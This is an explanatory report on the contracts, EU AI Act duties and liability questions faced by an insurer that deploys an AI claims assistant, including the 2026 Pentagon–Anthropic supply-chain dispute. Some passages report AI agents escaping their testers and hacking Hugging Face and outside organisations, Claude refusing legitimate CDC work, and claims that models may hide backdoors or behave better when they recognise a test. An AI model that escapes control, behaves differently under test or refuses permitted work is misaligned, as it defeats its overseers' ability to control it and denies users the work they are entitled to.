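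Under EU law, some companies that build on a model have a right to documents from its developer, which may fill a few of these gaps. But the insurer will still learn the most about its assistant from its own tests.

AWS's terms let customers test its services and compare them with others, but a customer that does so must give AWS all the information needed to repeat the test. If this requirement applies to private safety tests, an insurer that tests with real claims could have to share them with AWS. To avoid this, the insurer can use invented claims or ask AWS to confirm that the requirement does not apply.

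### What notice does it get of a change?

The notice that a vendor must give depends on the kind of change, and the firmest promises concern data and contract terms.

| Event | Notice to the insurer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic changes its standard terms or prices | 30 days, or none if a change in the law requires new terms |
| Anthropic hires another company to process personal data | Reasonable notice, then 15 days to object |
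| A security breach exposes personal data at Anthropic | Within 48 hours of Anthropic learning of it |
| AWS carries out scheduled maintenance | Reasonable efforts to give notice, except in an emergency |
| OpenAI retires a generally available model | Normally at least six months, with exceptions |
| Anthropic adjusts a safety filter | No period in its commercial terms |
| Anthropic discovers that a model gives dangerous advice | No period in its commercial terms |

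Under Anthropic's data agreement, a "Security Breach" involves the loss, alteration or exposure of personal data. If a thief copied one policyholder's claim, Anthropic would have to tell the insurer within two days of finding out. That clause would not apply if Anthropic discovered that the model often told people to stay in a flooded house. Anthropic might well warn its customers anyway, but the insurer could not hold it to a deadline.

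A dated model version protects against some unexpected changes, but the vendor can still alter the filters around it, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5 under the same name in July. National Law Review advises customers to monitor performance continuously, because a rise in errors may be the first sign of an undisclosed update.

A small sample may not reveal even a large rise in errors. Suppose the assistant normally gets 2 per cent of answers wrong, and an employee checks 50 random answers each week. If a change tripled the error rate, the employee would expect to find three errors instead of one. But three or more would also turn up by chance in about four weeks a year, so the insurer couldn't tell whether anything had changed. With 200 answers a week, the employee would expect 12 errors instead of four, and 12 or more would turn up by chance less than once in 20 years.

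## What happens when a government refuses the vendor's terms?

Large banks had enough influence to change how Anthropic monitors their traffic, but they still accepted its rules on use. A government has more power, because it can insist on its own terms in every contract it signs and can use national-security law to keep a vendor out of its suppliers' products as well as its own. Microsoft cut off a customer when it disabled an Israeli military unit's subscriptions, but in early 2026 a customer, the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), cut off its vendor, Anthropic.

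### The two uses Anthropic excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for this work, so the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a person deciding that it should.

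At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

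Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave, and that in mass surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A developer is well placed to make such claims about its own model. Amodei also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. A developer has no special authority on that political judgement, though it may still decline to sell.

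The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, decides how to use lawful force. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, emphasised the operational uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position.

According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. If Michael's account is right, this was a serious defect in Anthropic's proposal, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to respond. The two sides could have fixed it by agreeing on exceptions in advance.

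In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

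Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, although Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the underlying determination until 19 March, 16 days after the date on the document.

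### How much control did Anthropic have?

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo, which said that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden backdoors. The evidence in the California case did not support this. Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company could not open, change or shut down the copy in use. By August the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors.

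Anthropic had much less control over the Pentagon's Claude than it would have over an insurer's claims assistant.

| | Insurer using Anthropic's own API | Pentagon using Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic see the prompts? | Its systems can, and approved staff can read some flagged conversations | No |
| Can Anthropic's filters block a request? | Yes | No; monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read |
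| Can Anthropic switch the model off? | Yes | No |
| Who trains a new version? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who tests it before use? | Insurer, if it chooses to | Cloud hosts and the Pentagon |
| How can Anthropic enforce its limits on use? | Monitoring, suspension and the contract | The contract |

Anthropic's remaining influence came from training Claude to refuse some tasks, since refusals trained into the model's weights persist wherever the model runs. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem. The incident shows that a developer's training can obstruct legitimate government work, but also that a cooperative developer can fix the problem.

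### What did Anthropic know about military use?

Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it had to learn about particular operations from the Pentagon, its contractors or the press. But after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, Michael cited the conversation as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working when the military needed it.

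Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports about the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the reports, which Anthropic put before the court, the company had raised concerns with the software firm Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Lin found no record of whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the operation's legality or something else. She noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

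The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement, while the military was still using Claude. Palantir's Maven system, which helps the military choose targets, was reportedly running Claude. Newsweek reported in November that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

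According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. His answer is consistent with the court evidence about Anthropic's access. It also means that if Claude did contribute to a mistake, Anthropic might never get the information it needs to fix the fault. The Pentagon could share that information without giving Anthropic any say over its operations, but a vendor may hesitate to ask for it after an earlier question was used against it.

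### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had based the designation on two laws. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a challenge under the broader procurement law goes directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, while Anthropic could challenge the designation under the narrower defence law in an ordinary trial court.

In March, Lin temporarily blocked the narrower designation. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the broader one while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war. Final rulings followed in August and September.

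| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which covers national-security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
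| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2-1 |

Lin ruled that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor but not to punish Anthropic for its views. She relied partly on the officials' later conduct, which she found hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close". In the following weeks, the government also discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model, for cybersecurity.

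### A vendor's influence as a security risk

The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) began with the 2018 Act's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that anyone might "manipulate" how a product is built or run so that it no longer performs some function. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this met the definition. They thought the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions.

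Anthropic answered that it could not access a deployed model to turn it off. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber". In other words, the Pentagon could refuse an update but would then fall further behind every year.

The Act also requires an agency to consider less intrusive measures. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government could simply have stopped buying Claude. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break, because the Pentagon would otherwise have had to examine every possible use of Claude by each of its main contractors.

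The majority's best argument is the one about new versions. Every customer that rents a model depends on its developer in this way, as the insurer would find when the developer retired the version it had tested. But the argument applies equally to OpenAI, Google and any other developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

The majority's treatment of free speech raises a similar difficulty. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed. This is good evidence that campaigning alone did not cause the designation. But Anthropic could also influence Claude through training throughout that period, so the same chronology suggests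 that this ability was not the cause either, whereas Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was new.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Act lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as requiring deliberately subversive and deceptive conduct. She thought Congress had not meant the Act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words indicated the threats it had in mind.

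Henderson's reading seems more convincing for limits written into a contract, because the customer knows about them and can plan around them. The majority's concern is stronger for refusals trained into the model, which a customer may discover only when it needs an answer urgently.

### The same influence corrects faults

A developer's influence over its model is valuable for safety because nobody else can correct a fault in the original training. Suppose a military model that sorts aerial images processes 10,000 ambulances a week and misclassifies one in 200 as an armoured vehicle, making 50 errors a week. The Pentagon could warn its analysts or stop using the model for this task, but only the developer could retrain it. If the Pentagon took six weeks to test the corrected version, the old one would make another 300 errors while it remained in use.

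That delay may be worth accepting, since the tests protect the Pentagon against a bad or malicious update. Under the existing arrangement, Anthropic could make a correction but not install it. Lin noted that the Pentagon did not explain in its documents why its own testing was inadequate.

The government could reply that tests can miss behaviour a developer has hidden, or that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. This is a real weakness, but changing vendors does not remove it. A government that wanted no outside influence would need to train its own models, or maintain an open-weight model without the developer's help, and would have to find and repair the faults itself.

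Limits on use are harder to classify. If a developer's tests show that a model cannot safely control a weapon, a ban on that use works much like the weight limit on a bridge. The customer may know more about the situation it plans to use the model in, but it should at least see the test results before it overrides the limit. A contract could require the developer to supply them and let a named official authorise exceptions. This would give the military a quick decision and leave a record of who made it.

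The break with Anthropic also created a risk during the changeover. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, and until then they would be using a model from a company the Pentagon had declared a threat. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover. Without such help, a customer may be left with a model that nobody is maintaining.

### The effect on other customers

Hegseth's announcement appeared to force every military supplier to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, but the government described a much narrower designation in court. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department conceded in the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for other customers. It conceded that they could even use an ordinary licensed copy to write software for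 a national-security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

Those concessions did not concern the broader designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld. After that ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A software company that serves both the Pentagon and insurers might decide it is simpler to use one model for all its customers. An insurer that bought its claims assistant from that company could then lose a model it had spent months testing because of a dispute over weapons.

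Neither case is over. After the California ruling, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. A week later, Michael insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The broader designation was still in force at the time.

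On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* lists Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, among the request's supporters. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

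Congress could also settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing in California, mentions a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from designating an American company merely for declining contract terms. Such a law would protect vendors that refuse openly, but the Pentagon could still buy from another vendor.

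### What other public contracts require

Other governments and agencies have divided control differently.

| Terms | Updates | Limits on use | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Pentagon terms before the dispute | Anthropic trains new versions; cloud hosts and the Pentagon test them | Two prohibited uses | Anthropic cannot see prompts |
| OpenAI's 2026 Pentagon agreement, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI maintains the model and its safeguards in the cloud | Lawful purposes, with conditions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance | Depends on contract terms that are not fully public |
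| White House buying guidance for civilian agencies (April 2025) | Agencies should get notice of new AI features | Depends on the contract | No training of commercial models on non-public data without the agency's consent |
| EU model clauses (2025 version) | Supplier must keep the system compliant after substantial changes | An intended purpose, set out in the contract | Supplier uses the public body's data only for the contract, unless they agree otherwise |

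OpenAI announced its agreement just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It accepted the principle of lawful use but kept the model on cloud systems where it could run its own safeguards. In an internal memo published by The Information and described in Lin's ruling, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater". The criticism may be fair if the safeguards cannot recognise a prohibited operation from individual prompts. Even so, OpenAI appears to have kept more technical control than Anthropic had, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a vendor's influence is itself the danger.

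Civilian agencies follow different rules. In April 2025, the White House told them to protect their data and avoid dependence on a single vendor, in guidance that does not cover national-security systems. Further guidance in December 2025 requires language models bought by agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. If a vendor fails to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. These rules therefore depend on someone being able to alter the model's behaviour, which the D.C. Circuit majority treated as a risk.

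In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, proposed a clause closer to the Pentagon's position. The draft would have let agencies use AI for any lawful government purpose and barred a system from refusing work because of the vendor's policies. A rule this broad could create a safety problem if it did not distinguish a vendor's political objection from a warning that the model gives unreliable answers.

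The EU's model clauses are voluntary and require more of the supplier. The full version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. A lighter version covers other systems. Both leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract. The parties write down the intended purpose, so a city that buys a model to sort housing applications cannot assume the supplier has checked it for detecting benefit fraud. The clauses give a small public buyer a useful starting point for negotiation, but a city that spends as little as the insurer does may still have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

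## When does EU law treat the customer as the model's provider?

The EU's AI Act applies whatever the contract says, unlike the EU's model contract clauses, which apply only when a buyer and a supplier adopt them. The Act places duties on the company that develops a general-purpose model, the company that builds a product with it and the organisation that uses the product. A customer that changes a model becomes the legal provider of the changed model only if the change is enormous. An insurer is much more likely to take on heavy duties by using its assistant for a purpose that the Act classifies as high-risk.

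### Models, products and roles

The Act distinguishes AI models, such as Llama, from AI systems. The claims assistant is a system because it combines Llama with an interface, instructions and documents so that people can use it.

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and work in many products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 operations (single arithmetic steps). If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning that it could do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society.

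| Role | Who holds it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name | Document the model; inform companies that build on it; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | As above, for the most capable models | Also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft |
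| Provider of an AI system | Company that builds a product and offers or uses it under its own name | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI; for a high-risk system, also manage its risks, document it and assess it before launch |
| Deployer | Organisation that uses a system under its own authority | Lighter duties, mostly for high-risk systems |

The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a model's provider and a system's provider can be different companies, each with its own duties. One company can also hold several roles. If the insurer sells policies in the EU and runs its assistant on Llama 3.1 70B through Bedrock, Meta is the model's provider. The insurer is the assistant's provider, because it built the assistant and offers it under its own name. It is also the deployer, because it uses the assistant in its business. AWS is probably not the model's provider,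 since the guidelines give that role to the developer even when another company hosts the model for download.

A customer can become a model's provider without changing the model. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, a customer that builds it into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead of the developer. The insurer should therefore check the licence for this exclusion before choosing a model.

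### One third of the original training

The Act does not specify when a customer that modifies a model becomes its provider, so the Commission proposed a test in its guidelines. The customer becomes the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission considers this likely when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

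For many language models, a customer can estimate the computation used in training as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out how the weights should change.

Suppose the insurer's model has 70 billion weights and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If each of the 5,000 claim files contains 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, the insurer's training data comes to 100 million tokens.

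| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Threshold | One third of the original | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Insurer's fine-tuning | 6 × 70 billion × 100 million | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| Fallback threshold for an ordinary model | One third of 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Fallback threshold for a model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

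The insurer would use only 1/50,000 of the computing needed to reach the threshold. Under the guidelines' assumptions about an Nvidia H100 chip, a single chip could do the insurer's fine-tuning in about a day but would take about 135 years to reach the threshold. Three passes through the files would triple the insurer's computing but still leave it far below the threshold.

The guidelines do not say whether repeated modifications count together toward the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) therefore advises customers to track their modifications. An insurer that repeated its fine-tuning every month would need more than 4,000 years to reach the threshold, so this advice matters mainly to companies with far more data.

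The fallback figures apply when the customer cannot be expected to know how much computing the original training took and cannot estimate it. A publisher that trained the same 70-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens would use 4.2 × 10^22 operations, which is only 2 per cent of the true threshold but more than the lower fallback. So a customer could become a provider because the developer kept its training figures secret. The insurer would not become a provider either way, since its training would use about 1/800 of the lower fallback.

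A customer that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the customer must also notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the extra safety duties for the modified model.

The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission's *General FAQ* limits provider status to modifications above one third, while the guidelines call that figure an "indicative criterion". Under the guidelines, a smaller change could therefore still make a customer the provider if its effect were significant enough.

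### Does computing measure the right thing?

The experiments with insecure code showed that the amount of computing is a poor measure of how far a model's behaviour has changed. Endal, Vcric and colleagues, who work in legal compliance, also object in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025) that the threshold can miss changes that take little computing but substantially affect risk. They add that customers may struggle to estimate the computing without the developer's help.

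In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the extreme example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. The model's developer did not do the fine-tuning, and even a hateful chatbot is not a high-risk system, so nobody has to assess the new risks unless the organisation counts as a provider. They use this example to argue that some modifiers must count as providers, but the same gap exists when fine-tuning falls below the Commission's threshold for treating the modifier as a provider.

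One proposed hybrid test combines a computing threshold with "consequence scanning", which considers whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. For the insurer, consequence scanning might mean checking whether the tuned assistant has become more willing to help with false claims, which is much closer to the actual danger than the number of computing operations.

Another option is to measure the change in behaviour directly. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, consider comparing the original and modified models' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, and using computing and data as proxies for these measurements. The European Commission (2025) lists the study in a series that informed its guidelines.

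Direct measurement would be hard to turn into a rule, because customers fine-tune models to change their behaviour. A model that had learned the insurer's writing style might word every answer differently without being more dangerous, while one that agreed to help with fraud in one request out of 200 might look almost unchanged.

The insurer can apply a simple threshold before training, using a few numbers, and two people who do the calculation will get the same answer. A risk test requires judgement, and its result may be clear only after the insurer has paid for the training. The Commission wanted conditions that were easy to check because so many companies would need to check them.

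Lowering the threshold would also achieve less than critics might hope, because the provider of a model without systemic risk mainly has duties about documentation and copyright. If the insurer became the provider of its tuned Llama model, it would have to describe its claim files but would not have to test whether the model still refused to help with fraud. A duty to retest tuned models would address the objection more directly.

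Modifications below the threshold may never be documented. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original developer remains responsible for small modifications, although the Act does not require customers to report them. Meta, for example, cannot describe 5,000 claim files it has never seen. Orrick suggests that developers require customers to report their modifications, accept audits and cover any resulting fines. A developer can set these conditions in a commercial contract, but open-source terms leave less room for them.

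### Who is the modifier when the vendor runs the training?

On Bedrock, the insurer chooses the training files but AWS's machines change the weights. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment. A footnote suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, citing fine-tuning through an API as an example. If the original developer changes the weights, or someone else does so on its behalf, the result is legally still the same model.

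| Arrangement | Who chooses the data | Who controls the altered weights | Likely modifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning through the developer's API | Customer | Developer | Unclear; control of the weights points to the developer |
| Fine-tuning Llama on Bedrock | Customer | AWS stores them; the customer has exclusive use | Probably the customer, possibly AWS, but not Meta |
| Open weights on rented computers | Customer | Customer | Customer |

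Control of the weights is a sensible factor in deciding who the provider is, because whoever controls them can test or withdraw the altered model. But if it were the only factor, a developer with 10,000 fine-tuning customers could be responsible for describing 10,000 sets of confidential data. The customer seems the better choice to write most of the documentation, since it selected the data and knows what is in it.

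To separate the two parties' contributions to a failure, Hacker and Holweg suggest that an investigator repeat the harmful request on the original model, if the developer has kept it. If the original responds safely, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customer's changes. This comparison is useful but could be unfair to the insurer, because the same claim files might have done no harm to another developer's model.

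### When the product becomes high-risk

Article 25 of the Act concerns AI systems and does not depend on computing at all. It makes a customer the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- The customer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

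The last of these matters most to the insurer. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not handling claims for burst pipes. If the insurer's life insurance department used the assistant to recommend premiums, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk system, even if it hadn't changed the model's weights.

Experts differ on how much use makes a company a provider. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company becomes one as soon as its personnel department screens a few job applicants with ChatGPT, even if an employee checks the results. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, agrees that a company becomes a provider if it builds a tool to rank applicants. He is less certain about employees who use a general assistant to summarise or compare CVs, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary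 users into providers. The distinction seems reasonable, since a ranking can decide who gets an interview, while a summary leaves more of the judgement to a person. The same uncertainty would apply to an underwriter who asks a general assistant to summarise an applicant's medical history.

AI agents make the question harder. Suppose the insurer tells an agent to prepare life insurance renewals, and the agent estimates each customer's health risk without being told to. Schnurr considers this part of Article 25 poorly suited to agents because nobody chose a high-risk purpose in a case like this.

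Banning high-risk uses in its terms does not necessarily free a vendor from responsibility. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat such a ban as insufficient if the vendor's marketing or examples promote those uses.

A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the system's original assessment and it affects either the system's purpose or its compliance with the high-risk rules. The vendor can also make such a change. Schnurr gives the example of a recruitment system whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one that is noticeably more or less accurate. Whether this replacement is substantial depends largely on which changes the original assessment covered, so a vendor can reduce later disputes by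 describing its planned updates there.

Hacker and Holweg would extend the rebranding rule to general-purpose models. In their view, a company that called its assistant "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider, while one that chose "UnicornGPT" would not. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that read the Act differently. It sold a platform based on GPT-4 under a new name and concluded that it was not the model's provider. Its reading seems closer to the text, because Article 25 mentions only high-risk systems and a name on a product is not necessarily a claim to have developed the model. The insurer can avoid this dispute by not presenting Llama as its own work.

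Endal and colleagues also describe Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI agents to banks and insurers. It builds on Microsoft and OpenAI products without altering the models, and it excludes high-risk uses. After taking legal advice, it classed itself as a distributor rather than a provider for most clients. This is debatable, because the Act treats a company that integrates a model into a system as the provider of that system. An insurer that buys an assistant from such a company should ask who the provider is, because it could be the insurer itself.

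Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the suppliers will give. When a customer becomes the provider of somebody else's system, the original provider must normally cooperate with the customer, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk use. An insurer that ignored such a restriction could therefore lack much of the information it needs to carry out all its duties as a provider.

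### What the developer must tell the customer

Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them, without waiting for a request. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its design and size, the inputs it accepts and what a company needs to integrate the model. It also describes the kinds of data the developer used for training and testing, where the data came from and how the developer selected it. The developer must keep the documentation up to date, including when it trains the model further.

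An insurer could learn from these documents whether the developer intended the model to give advice, or which languages its training data included. It would learn much less about how the model handles a flood claim. Getting the documents may also take some effort. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that struggled to make sure OpenAI supplied them.

Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Meta probably cannot use this exemption for Llama 3.1, because the licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and the guidelines rule out such conditions. But developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so the insurer may have to wait until the 2027 deadline for Meta to comply.

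### Dates and enforcement

The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Only one of those standards had appeared by October.

| Date | What applies |
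|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules, including those for chatbots |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and life insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

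The insurer already has to make sure policyholders know they are talking to an AI system. If it started using the assistant to price life insurance, the high-risk duties would not apply until December 2027, but it would need to set up the record-keeping and testing well before then.

The Commission can now demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and require changes. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict or recall a model and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

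The first serious test of the EU's AI rules involves AI agents that escaped from the companies testing them. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

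Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One difficulty is that the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Commission can reply that, under its guidelines, a model's life begins when its main training run starts, and developers of the riskiest models must manage risks from then on. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), and there was no clear public report of a fine.

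Customers have a smaller part in enforcement. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. If a developer failed to supply the required documentation, the insurer could use the channel to complain, but it would have to give reasons. It could not use the channel to get compensation for wrong advice about flood cover, and the Act sets no standard for how often such advice must be right.

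## Whom can an injured third party sue?

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. Suppose an insurer's claims assistant, running on Claude, tells a policyholder that she can safely enter her flooded basement to photograph the damage, and she gets an electric shock. The liability cap in Anthropic's contract with the insurer limits what the insurer can recover from Anthropic, but not what the policyholder can. She has her own contract with the insurer, but a friend who followed her into the basement would have no contract with any of the companies.

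### Carelessness, defects and shared blame

An injured person who has no contract with the company she is suing usually relies on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, she must show that the company owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it failed to do so, and that the failure caused her loss. Negligence is easier to prove against the insurer, which chose to give policyholders safety advice and could have tested that advice. To prove that Anthropic was careless, she would need to know how it trained and tested Claude.

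Courts in many countries also rarely let people claim purely financial losses from a company they have no relationship with, because one mistake could then lead to an almost unlimited number of claims. A policyholder who loses money through bad advice therefore has a much weaker case against the developer than one who is physically injured.

Under product liability, the injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but she does not have to prove carelessness, so even a careful manufacturer can lose. In the United States, product liability differs less from negligence because many courts judge a design by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. That test raises some of the same questions about what the developer could have done.

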